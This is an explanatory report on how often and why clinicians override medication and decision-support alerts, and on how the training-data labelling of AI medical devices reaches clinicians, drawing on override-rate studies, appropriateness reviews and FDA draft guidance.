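# How clinicians respond to decision-support alerts and to the labelling of AI medical devices

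## What are alerts and AI device labels, and what do they ask of clinicians?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice during care. Hospitals have used it for decades, largely to catch prescribing errors. Its most familiar form is the alert, a message that warns or advises about a particular patient or order. AI-enabled devices are newer, regulated medical devices that use a trained model to turn new data into predictions, which make up some or all of the device's output. Their manufacturers supply labelling that covers what the device is for, how to use it and, sometimes, which patients' data the model was trained on. Alerts and labels both protect patients by leading clinicians to avoid mistakes they would otherwise make, so neither works if clinicians ignore it.

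A hypothetical patient can illustrate both alerts and AI device labels. A 34-year-old woman falls from a ladder and arrives at a community hospital's emergency department with a broken wrist and a headache. She takes diazepam, a benzodiazepine, for muscle spasms. When the physician orders morphine for the wrist, an alert opens over the order screen, warning that opioids and benzodiazepines together can cause excessive sedation. The physician must cancel the order or enter a reason for going ahead.

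The physician also sends her for a CT scan of the head. An AI tool checks each new scan for bleeding inside the skull and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's worklist. It doesn't move hers. The manufacturer states, several pages into the tool's instructions for use, that the training scans came from two university hospitals and two models of scanner, and that a tenth of the patients were under 40. This hospital owns neither model of scanner, and the physician's screen shows none of this information.

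### How an alert comes about

By 2017 more than 90 per cent of US hospitals had electronic health records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The software is usually part of the system clinicians use to place orders. It can catch an order for a drug the patient is known to be allergic to, or an omission, such as a missing order for clot prevention after a joint replacement.

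Most existing systems run on explicit rules that people wrote. *Beyond the threshold* describes these rules using terms from Wright and colleagues. The trigger is the event that makes the software evaluate the rule, the input data are the facts about the patient that the rule uses, and the intervention is the action the software may then take. For the woman with the broken wrist, the trigger is the morphine order, the input is her medication list and the intervention is the warning box.

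A real rule can have several conditions. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes an alert for stroke patients, who may be unable to swallow safely and so need a swallowing test before they take anything by mouth. The software evaluates the rule when a nurse scans the barcode of a medication that is due. It checks for any of three indications of a known or suspected stroke, then whether the drug is to be taken by mouth, and finally whether anyone has done the swallowing test. If nobody has, the nurse sees the alert.

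The medical knowledge behind such rules often comes from a database that the software vendor supplies and hospital staff adjust. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, seven of the eleven types of medication alert at two hospitals in Riyadh included local changes. A rule fires whenever its conditions are met, even if the order is sensible. At the Riyadh hospitals, for example, a physician could set off the dose alert by combining tablets of different strengths to prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner.

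An alert from a predictive model depends on a score rather than on conditions that someone has written out. Developers train the model on many past cases, and it turns a patient's vital signs, test results or images into a score, often an estimate of risk. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software issues an alert when a score crosses it. A lower threshold catches more of the true cases but also produces more false alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft of non-binding guidance for manufacturers, includes alert thresholds among the settings that users may be able to change for one patient, one site or a whole hospital network.

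The useful number for a clinician who receives such an alert is its positive predictive value, the share of alerts in which the patient has or will have the named problem. This depends on how common the problem is among the patients as well as on the model. The FDA draft gives the example of a fictitious device that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". The device detects 84 per cent of people who have the disease and correctly clears 83 per cent of those who do not. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have the disease, it flags 168 correctly and 136 wrongly, which gives a positive predictive value of 55 per cent. If a clinic used the device on 1,000 patients of whom only 20 had the disease, and the two accuracy figures held, the device would flag about 17 correctly and 167 wrongly, so fewer than one alert in ten would be correct.

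### Passive alerts, interruptive alerts and hard stops

Alerts also differ in how much they interrupt the clinician's work. A passive alert, such as a coloured flag in the record, lets the clinician keep working, while an interruptive alert stops the work until the clinician responds. *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol*, the plan for a trial of decision support in primary care, also distinguishes optional alerts, which the clinician may ignore without explanation, from mandatory ones, which require the clinician to take the recommended action or give a reason for refusing it.

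A hard stop blocks the order, either entirely or until someone else approves it. A soft stop lets the clinician proceed after entering a reason, as with the morphine order. A literature review by Yale researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, makes this distinction. But *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, so the morphine warning would count as one. Studies of "hard stops" may therefore cover different kinds of alert, and only the stricter kind takes the decision away from the clinician.

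Clinicians override an alert when they go ahead with an action despite it. The override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number shown. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, allowed a broad definition of "override" that includes non-response and limited response as well as dismissal. Under that definition, a physician who never noticed a passive flag and one who read a warning and disagreed with it both count towards the override rate.

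Some overrides are appropriate, meaning that reviewers of the patient's record judge them clinically justified. *On the alert*, which came out of a European workshop, points out that a warning about excessive sedation from a benzodiazepine and an opioid is of little use when the patient is under anaesthetic. Override rates for medication alerts are high, but the rate alone doesn't show how much good advice clinicians rejected.

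### What counts as labelling

US law distinguishes a device's label from its labelling. The label is the text or graphics on the immediate container. Labelling includes all the labels plus any written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies the device. FDA's *Device Labeling* extends this to posters, pamphlets, brochures and instruction books, including material that joins the device only after shipment. Much AI software has no container, and people commonly use "label" for all of this information.

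A model card is a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format for machine learning in general in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, with a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments as worked examples. A card of one or two pages would list intended and out-of-scope uses, and would break performance down by groups of people, instruments and environments. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to give full details of the training data, and asked in that case for a minimum, such as how the relevant factors were distributed in the data. Their intended readers included software developers, policymakers, organisations choosing a model and the people it affects, without singling out clinicians.

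*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians. The label summarises the model, how it calculates its score and how well it performed, and gives directions for use and warnings. An example label, for a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), warned clinicians to use the model only in settings where it had been evaluated, and not after a patient's first episode of sepsis. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) compares model cards to nutrition labels and encourages physicians to check whether the data behind a tool represent their own patients and practice. The FDA's draft recommends that labelling describe the training data but leaves the model card optional.

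### Why the training data matter

The training-data description in a label or model card states which patients, sites and equipment the model learned from. This information is relevant to generalisation, which is how well a model performs on patients and equipment outside its training data. Training reinforces any pattern that helps the model get the right answer, including patterns unrelated to disease.

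The FDA draft describes how an image model can learn features peculiar to one scanner, one clinic or one group of patients. If every diseased case in the training set came from the same machine, or if the photographs of melanomas included a ruler, the model can score well by detecting the machine or the ruler. A test on data with the same quirk will not expose the error. At a hospital with different equipment, the shortcut no longer works, and the model may fail on cases that any radiologist would find easy. A model may also perform worse on types of patients with only a few examples in its training data.

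An accurate model can also be dangerous when used for the wrong purpose. Sendak and colleagues describe a model that predicted death among patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as lower-risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma to intensive care, where they received more treatment. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed less care could have seriously harmed these patients.

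Clinicians cannot see any of this in the output. In ACR Bulletin's *AI Transparency* (2021), members of the Duke University group that developed the Model Facts label recalled that one user believed their sepsis model read the clinical notes for signs of infection, when it used only structured data such as vital signs and medications. Other users, once familiar with a tool, began to consider using it for untested purposes.

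### From a message to a better decision

The morphine warning appeared automatically as the physician was placing the order, and it was about this particular woman. Designers of decision support aim for this. *Putting Meaning into Meaningful Use* argues that software should offer a tool in the appropriate setting without clinicians having to activate it. The training-data description, by contrast, was in a document that the physician would have had to look for, and the physician may not even have known that an AI tool was in use.

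The two messages also differ in who checks whether they apply to the patient. Before the morphine warning appeared, the software had already compared the order with the woman's own medication list. A training-data description covers a population, so the physician has to compare the patient with it and judge whether the differences matter. The warning gives the physician a reason to doubt their own plan and points to an obvious alternative, another painkiller, while the training-data description is a reason to doubt a machine's output and leaves open what to do instead.

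For such a description to prevent an error, five things have to happen:

1. **The label contains the relevant fact.** The manufacturer must have recorded the patients' ages and the models of scanner. A bare total of scans would be no help.
2. **The clinician reads it.** This could happen during training on the tool or during a shift, but the physician has to remember the fact when it counts.
3. **The clinician sees that it bears on this patient.** Her age is in the record. The model of the scanner down the corridor is something an emergency physician may never have had reason to learn.
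4. **The clinician changes the decision.** Triage tools of this kind only notify staff and reorder the queue, as the AMA guide explains, and a physician must still read the images. Here the change would be a call to the radiologist, asking for this scan to come first.
5. **The change is right.** If the tool missed a bleed, the call could save hours. If there was no bleed, the call may have delayed someone else's scan.

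The fifth step is easy to overlook because a gap in the training data makes performance uncertain but not necessarily poor. In the FDA's fictitious example, patients under 40 and patients over 79 each made up a tenth of the training set. The device detected 84.9 per cent of cases in the younger group and 82.1 per cent in the older one, against 84 per cent overall. A physician who distrusted its results for younger patients because few were in the training set would have been wrong.

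Alerts have to pass the same tests, but the software does much of what the early ones require. It supplies the fact, puts it on the screen and links it to the patient, though even an interruptive alert cannot make anyone read it. The clinician then still has to change course, and be right to do so. Evidence about alerts can therefore help to predict what clinicians do with a warning once it is in front of them, but it cannot show whether they would open a label or recognise that its description of other people applies to their own patient.

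## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they right to?

Clinicians override most medication alerts. Published override rates usually range from half to nearly all alerts. Reviewers who check the patients' records tend to judge more than half of the overrides appropriate, but for some types of alert they have judged most overrides inappropriate. Much of the variation comes from differences in software and patients, and some from how researchers count.

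### Override rates

Drug-interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together, are the most studied kind. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of these alerts (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in the individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), gave a higher average of 90 per cent (interval 85 to 95).

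Neither average is a good guide to what happens at a particular hospital. The 2024 analysis had an I² of 100 per cent, which means that practically all the variation between its studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Its confidence interval shows how precisely it estimates the average, and individual hospitals can fall well outside that interval, so one where clinicians override 60 per cent of interaction alerts could be quite ordinary.

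Override rates for other alerts vary even more. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio found in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9 per cent of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts they received in 2023. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a much lower rate for alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts between 2020 and 2024, or 37 per cent. The rate was 4 per cent in emergency care and 57 per cent in rheumatology.

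Most of these figures come from software logs. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) instead watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69 per cent of 199 alerts, so high override rates are not just an artefact of the logs.

Fewer studies have assessed whether clinicians were right to override. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. One of the largest, on outpatient prescribing, covered 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6 per cent). Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides in detail and judged 53 per cent appropriate.

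Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, looked only at interaction alerts, in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years, prescribers accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 alerts. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2 per cent) appropriate. This figure may not hold for other prescribers, because the heaviest overriders might be careless or might see patients for whom the alerts are usually wrong.

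At a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, or 92 per cent. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, classified the reasons physicians entered. In a third of overrides the physician said they would monitor the patient, in 27 per cent that they would adjust the dose, and in 26 per cent that the patient had already tolerated the combination. In 13 per cent the physician selected no reason. The researchers did not study what happened to the patients, so it is unclear how many of the overrides were safe.

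### Which overrides are appropriate

How often overrides are appropriate depends heavily on what the alert is about. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, rounded to whole numbers. It uses the figures they list for each study, which sometimes differ from the ranges in their abstract.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden (%) | Overrides judged appropriate (%) | Studies that judged appropriateness |
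|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91 | 83–100 | 7 |
| Drug interaction | 56–96 | 0–84 | 8 |
| Dose | 82–97 | 44–89 | 3 |
| Kidney function | 74–97 | 12–88 | 4 |
| Older patients or age | 2–87 | 14–57 | 3 |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96 | 82–98 | 2 |
| Formulary (suggests the hospital's or insurer's preferred drug) | 61–85 | 57–83 | 2 |

Allergy alerts have the most consistent record. In every study that judged overrides of these alerts, reviewers found at least 83 per cent appropriate. Data from Birmingham suggest why. Only 9.7 per cent of the allergy alerts there concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related one. The most common recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea. In 70 per cent of alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Masud and colleagues treat this as a sign that the patient tolerated the drug,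 though they did not check each chart for a reaction.

The results for interaction alerts vary so widely that a single figure would be of little use. The lowest, zero, comes from an intensive-care study of overrides that clinicians had marked "inaccurate warning". Without it, the results still range from 12 per cent in the large outpatient study to 84 per cent in another intensive-care study. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread in their newer set of studies, where the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent.

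Alerts about kidney function warn that a patient's kidneys may be too weak to clear a drug, or that the dose should be lower. In several studies, overrides of these alerts seem to be appropriate less often than other overrides. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the researchers judged about 60 per cent of all overrides appropriate, but only 26.4 per cent of overrides of age-based alerts and 2.2 per cent of overrides of kidney-function alerts. The kidney-function figure is well below 12 per cent, the bottom of the table's range for those alerts.

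Some of the extreme figures rest on very few cases. The 2 per cent override rate for alerts about older patients comes from an intensive-care study with only 21 such overrides, of which reviewers considered three appropriate. Because clinicians accepted nearly all of these alerts, the low share of appropriate overrides is weak evidence of how they handled the alerts as a whole.

### How reviewers judge an override

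Most studies use much the same method to judge whether overrides were appropriate. A group of physicians, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines, earlier papers and their own experience. Two reviewers then read the patient's record and apply the criteria independently. If they disagree, they discuss the case or ask a third person to decide.

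Researchers use a statistic called kappa to report how well the two reviewers agreed, corrected for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). The correction matters here because most overrides get the same verdict. Two reviewers who each labelled a random 90 per cent of cases appropriate would agree 82 per cent of the time. If two reviewers who used the label equally often agreed on 91 per cent of cases, kappa would be only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

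Agreement between raters was high in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, with kappa from 0.79 to 0.97. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower agreement among a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse who judged 382 alerts from a Korean emergency department. Kappa was 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant to the patient and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded well. The alerts were passive, so physicians had not entered reasons for the raters to consider.

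High agreement shows only that reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, so the criteria could still be wrong. Slight and colleagues classed overrides for whole groups of drug combinations as inappropriate because of the risk the combinations carried. These included 34 overrides that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous reaction to too much serotonin. If a panel had considered those 34 acceptable, the share of appropriate overrides would have been 75 per cent instead of 68.

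The criteria for an appropriate override can also depend on local practice. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), a study of high-dose alerts in intensive care, found that all but three of 429 overrides for continuous infusions were appropriate, because the doses followed the hospital's own guidelines. The alert used a general maximum from a commercial database. A hospital with stricter guidelines could have judged the same overrides differently.

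"Will monitor as recommended" is among the most common reasons prescribers give for an override, and many studies accept it as a good one. Slight and colleagues checked whether the monitoring took place. They allowed two weeks for a blood test of digoxin, a heart drug, and three weeks for a clotting test in patients on warfarin. Prescribers had promised to monitor in 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, but according to the records only 43 of these (35.5 per cent) led to the monitoring. Prescribers did what their stated reason implied in 214 of all 338 appropriate overrides.

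Counting only overrides that were both appropriate and followed through would therefore lower the success rate from 68 to 43 per cent of the sample, although some tests may have been done elsewhere and not recorded. Some overrides are reasonable only if someone then checks the patient's blood, and most studies of appropriateness do not separate cases where this happened from cases where it did not.

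There is less evidence about whether overrides are appropriate than about how often they happen. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported an override rate and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

### Why override rates are hard to compare

The first difficulty is deciding which alerts to count. Becker's Hospital Review reports that clinicians in the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues overrode 73.3 per cent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Poly and colleagues give 46.2 per cent for the same study, but they also include age, kidney and formulary alerts, which probably explains the gap. The 46.2 per cent is also the bottom of their range for all 23 studies, so that range depends on which alerts are counted.

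Researchers also have to decide how to count responses that neither accept nor refuse an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 59.6 per cent of the time and asked for a reminder at the next visit another 14.6 per cent of the time. Counting those deferrals as overrides, as the broad definition used by Ray and colleagues would allow, raises the rate to 74 per cent. The most common reason for overriding the alert was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, which is not really a rejection of the advice.

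#### Repeated alerts

An override rate counts alerts, but the decision is what matters clinically. In Birmingham, the 101,492 allergy alerts concerned 9,111 patients, an average of 11.1 each. Suppose a physician establishes that a patient who once felt sick after codeine can safely take morphine. If the software warns about the allergy each time someone orders morphine during the stay, that one sensible decision may be counted as 11 overrides. A warning that the physician heeds may appear only once, because the patient gets a different drug.

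Repeated alerts raise the override rate even when clinicians' judgement has not changed. They can also raise the share of overrides judged appropriate if reviewers sample alerts rather than patients, because one justified decision can account for many of the alerts that might be sampled.

#### Filtered alerts

Hospitals that remove weak alerts before clinicians see them will tend to have lower override rates. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied used about 5,000 drug-interaction rules, which a committee had reviewed to cut false alarms. The software showed the least serious warnings without interrupting the prescriber, and for the most dangerous combinations it required the prescriber to stop one of the drugs. They analysed overrides of the middle group of alerts, which interrupted the prescriber, who could continue with the order by giving a reason. A 60 per cent override rate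 there is not equivalent to the same rate in a hospital that shows every warning in a commercial database.

Two intensive-care studies from one Boston hospital, both included by Poly and colleagues, show how much the software can affect override rates. The first covered alerts from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital used its own system, which staff had tuned over many years. The second covered alerts from 2016 and 2017, after the hospital had moved to a commercial system and lost much of that tuning. The override rate rose from 46 to 84 per cent for allergy alerts and from 56 to 92 per cent for interaction alerts. Clinicians may also have changed over those years, but a large increase in poor alerts is a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in clinicians' judgement.

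#### What happens after the click

Logs usually record what the clinician did when the alert appeared, but the clinician may later cancel an order they kept or place again one they dropped. In the Korean emergency department, physicians often dropped an order after a warning and then placed it again. Park and colleagues counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, and found an override rate of 92.9 per cent. An earlier study of the same department, using logs alone, had found a rate of 61.9 per cent.

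Part of that increase may have occurred because the newer study sampled from the 20 medication alerts that physicians overrode most often, and because the hospital had changed its drug database. But the logs also undercounted overrides within the sample. They recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, whereas reviewers who read the records found 355 overrides in total, so physicians had overridden at least 155 of those 182 alerts.

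Conversely, a physician may override an interaction alert, then reconsider and stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram an hour later. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* makes this point about a system whose alerts physicians frequently overrode. In a survey, 88.4 per cent of respondents still rated the system moderately to very useful.

Other staff can also intervene. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where software and pharmacists both check prescriptions. Of 73,496 problem prescriptions that physicians left unrevised after an alert, the system as a whole still intercepted 8 per cent. Of 50,418 that physicians did revise, 69 per cent were counted as successfully intercepted. Nearly a third of the revisions therefore failed to resolve the problem,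 which an acceptance rate would not have shown.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

Few studies measure whether an override harmed the patient. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed had data on clinical outcomes, and five of the 23 that Poly and colleagues reviewed had data on adverse drug events (injuries from the use of a medicine). All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review with such data reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

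The most detailed evidence comes from the Boston hospital's intensive-care units in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers judged whether 2,448 overrides were appropriate, then looked for adverse drug events among the patients who had received the drug in question. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times higher when the override was inappropriate. The difference appeared for every type of alert. For interaction alerts, there were 11.4 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. For kidney-function alerts, the rates were 30.8 and zero.

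These results suggest that reviewers can distinguish riskier overrides from safer ones, but they are weaker evidence that the overrides caused harm. Reviewers judged 52 of the 56 events to be only possibly due to the drug. Many of the events were a lengthening of the QT interval on the heart tracing, which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but may cause no symptoms. Whether an override was judged appropriate depended partly on how long this interval was beforehand. Patients whose interval was already long may therefore have been more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross the threshold for an event, regardless of the new drug's effect.

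In the same study, inappropriate overrides were associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care. Here the causation could easily run the other way, because patients who stay longer receive more drugs and have more time to suffer a reaction.

Wong and colleagues studied high-dose alerts in the same units over much the same period. They included alerts for doses at least 5 per cent above the recommended daily maximum and for high doses of particularly risky drugs. Clinicians overrode 93.0 per cent of 1,525 alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Insulin by infusion accounted for the most overrides, with 262, all of them appropriate. Only 15 overrides looked like data-entry errors, such as an extra zero.

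The main result was again a higher rate of harm after inappropriate overrides, 5.0 events per 100 against 1.3. Nurses gave the drug after 791 of the appropriate overrides, and ten patients' records showed an adverse event. They gave it after only 20 of the inappropriate ones, with one adverse event, in a patient with a kidney injury who became confused while taking an antibiotic at a dose too high for their kidneys. If all 11 events had been distributed at random among the 811 cases, the smaller group would have had at least one about a quarter of the time. The paper reports a *p*-value below 0.001 for the difference, which these counts cannot support.

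The event rate here also depends on the denominator. In 139 of the 159 inappropriate overrides, the patient never received the drug. Counting one event in all 159 gives 0.6 per 100, slightly below the 0.8 per 100 for appropriate overrides. A pharmacist, a nurse or the prescriber probably caught many of the bad orders in time. That kept patients safe, but it also means we can learn little from the study about how dangerous the orders would have been.

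Reviewers regarded the ten events after appropriate overrides as non-preventable. About half of the 11 events involved medicines that patients had been taking at home before they became critically ill. One patient, for example, became drowsy on their usual dose of alprazolam, a sedative, and staff halved the dose. An appropriate override can still be risky, so the patient may need closer monitoring.

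An earlier study of the Boston intensive-care units had similar results. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the agency's patient-safety website, researchers reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and found that the great majority of the overrides were appropriate and caused no harm. They identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that inappropriate overrides are more dangerous than appropriate ones, but they do not establish how much more dangerous, or how many injuries clinicians would have prevented by accepting the alerts.

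### From 1,000 alerts to inappropriate overrides

By a rough calculation from Slight and colleagues' primary care figures, prescribers would accept 400 of every 1,000 interaction alerts and override 600. If the sampled overrides were typical, 68.2 per cent of the 600, or about 409, would be appropriate. The other 191, about one in five of all alerts, would be inappropriate. In about 150 of the 409 appropriate overrides, the prescriber would not do what the stated reason for overriding implied, such as ordering a blood test.

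The same calculation gives very different results for other alerts, and the alerts with the highest override rates do not have the worst results. The two rows for kidney-function alerts are based on the earlier and later studies of the Boston intensive-care units.

| 1,000 alerts of each kind | Overridden | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, primary care (Slight and colleagues) | 600 | 409 | 191 |
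| High doses, intensive care (Wong and colleagues) | 930 | 826 | 104 |
| Kidney function, intensive care, 2009–2011 (Poly and colleagues) | 744 | 201 | 543 |
| Kidney function, intensive care, 2016–2017 (Poly and colleagues) | 971 | 850 | 121 |

These figures are approximate because reviewers judged samples or selected groups of overrides, and the table applies their verdicts to all of them. The two kidney rows show that the override rate can be misleading. It rose from 74 to 97 per cent, while inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts fell by more than three-quarters. The commercial system had added many warnings of little clinical importance, such as those about potassium and magnesium, and clinicians were right to override them. The extra alerts made the important ones a smaller share of the total but did not necessarily make anyone safer.

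A hospital therefore cannot infer negligence from a high override rate. If clinicians override 930 of 1,000 alerts and 826 of those overrides are appropriate, accepting every alert would have been wrong far more often than overriding every alert. Disciplining the clinicians with the highest override rates could punish those whose patients trigger the most false alarms.

Even when most overrides are justified, clinicians may still be missing the alerts that matter. In the sample that Park and colleagues reviewed, 340 of the 355 overrides (96 per cent) were justified. But only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, and physicians overrode 15 of those, more than half. If they had overridden every alert, 93 per cent of their overrides would still have been justified, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant.

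A high override rate does not show that an alert is bad. Clinicians sometimes override an alert but respond to it by monitoring the patient or changing the order later. An alert for a rare but lethal mistake may also be worth showing even if most of its warnings are false. If clinicians override 95 of every 100 such warnings and the other five stop fatal overdoses, few hospitals would want to turn the alert off. The override rate does not measure how much harm the accepted warnings prevent or how much time and attention the false ones take, and whether the interruptions are worthwhile depends on both.

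A low override rate doesn't show that an alert is good either, because clinicians can accept bad advice. Park and colleagues found eight cases in which the alert was irrelevant to the patient and the physician's response was also inappropriate. If an alert led physicians to withhold a needed antibiotic, it would have a high acceptance rate despite being harmful.

To find out whether alerts help, researchers have to compare clinicians who receive them with similar clinicians who don't, because a prescriber who cancels an order after a warning might have cancelled it anyway. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government-backed review, found moderately strong evidence that computerised ordering with medication-related decision support reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents adverse drug events, even though override rates were high. The evidence on drug interaction alerts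 is more limited. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which covers research up to the end of 2024, found only eight controlled studies and describes the benefit to patients as unproven.

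## Why do clinicians override alerts?

Clinicians override most alerts largely because most contain nothing useful about the patient. Repetition, bad timing and habit also contribute, and hospitals have their own reasons for leaving weak alerts switched on. Researchers have seldom measured "alert fatigue", the usual explanation for overrides, which is a decline in clinicians' response attributed to receiving too many alerts. A high override rate could also come from clinicians who read every alert and correctly reject most of them.

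### False alarms

Most alerts for a rare problem can be wrong even if the software is fairly accurate, as in the FDA's screening example. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem for whom the software issues an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the problem for whom it issues none. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the problem.

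Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An alert's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. Suppose 1 per cent of inpatients develop a dangerous complication, and an alert for it has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. Among 10,000 patients, 100 develop the complication and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 8 per cent of the other 9,900 patients, which is 792 false alarms. Only 90 of the 882 alerts, or 10.2 per cent, are correct.

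Even with perfect sensitivity, the positive predictive value would rise only to 11.2 per cent. But raising specificity to 99 per cent would cut the false alarms to 99 and make nearly half of the alerts correct.

A clinician who could tell the true alerts from the false ones would act on 90 and override 792, an override rate of 90 per cent with no mistakes. For clinicians who cannot tell them apart, acting on every alert is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a true alert is at least 8.8 times the burden of acting on a false one (792 divided by 90). A quick look at the patient easily meets that standard if the complication can kill, but stopping a drug that the patient needs may not.

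The same override rate can also result from a dangerous way of responding. People sometimes respond to a signal about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that this may partly explain how clinicians treat alerts. A clinician who heeded one alert in ten at random would also override 90 per cent of them, but would catch only nine of the 90 true cases.

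Many medication alerts are false alarms in a looser sense. The patient is taking both drugs, but the warning doesn't change what the right decision is. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston complained of such alerts. One said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it". The clinicians said they would tolerate false alarms about something critical, but that too many false alarms had made them distrust the alerts, and they now overrode most of them whether or not the alerts were right.

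Nurses and doctors have similar trouble with wearable monitors that track patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects of alerting in 30 of 48 studies. Several studies linked frequent alerts with low specificity to a weaker response from staff.

### Knowledge the software lacks

Some alerts are wrong because the software lacks information that the clinician has. Opioids commonly cause itching, and at the Boston hospital someone may have recorded a patient's itching as an allergy years ago. An allergy warning then appears with every new opioid order. One clinician described explaining an override in a note to the pharmacist, but the software didn't take the note into account and the alert appeared again. A sepsis alert can keep appearing for a patient whose blood pressure is always low.

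Other relevant knowledge may never reach the record. A general practitioner (GP) who has seen a patient for years may recognise at once that the patient is not their usual self. A clinician may plan to manage the risk with a blood test next week. Neither fact is available to software that checks only a medication list and recent results.

The reasons clinicians enter when they override alerts are a poor guide to how often such knowledge explains an override. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that common reasons such as "Will monitor" gave little insight into alert fatigue, and some prescribers never mean the reason literally. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), a junior doctor in Australia told interviewers that nobody had explained how to answer the alerts, "so you just choose something that makes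 sense".

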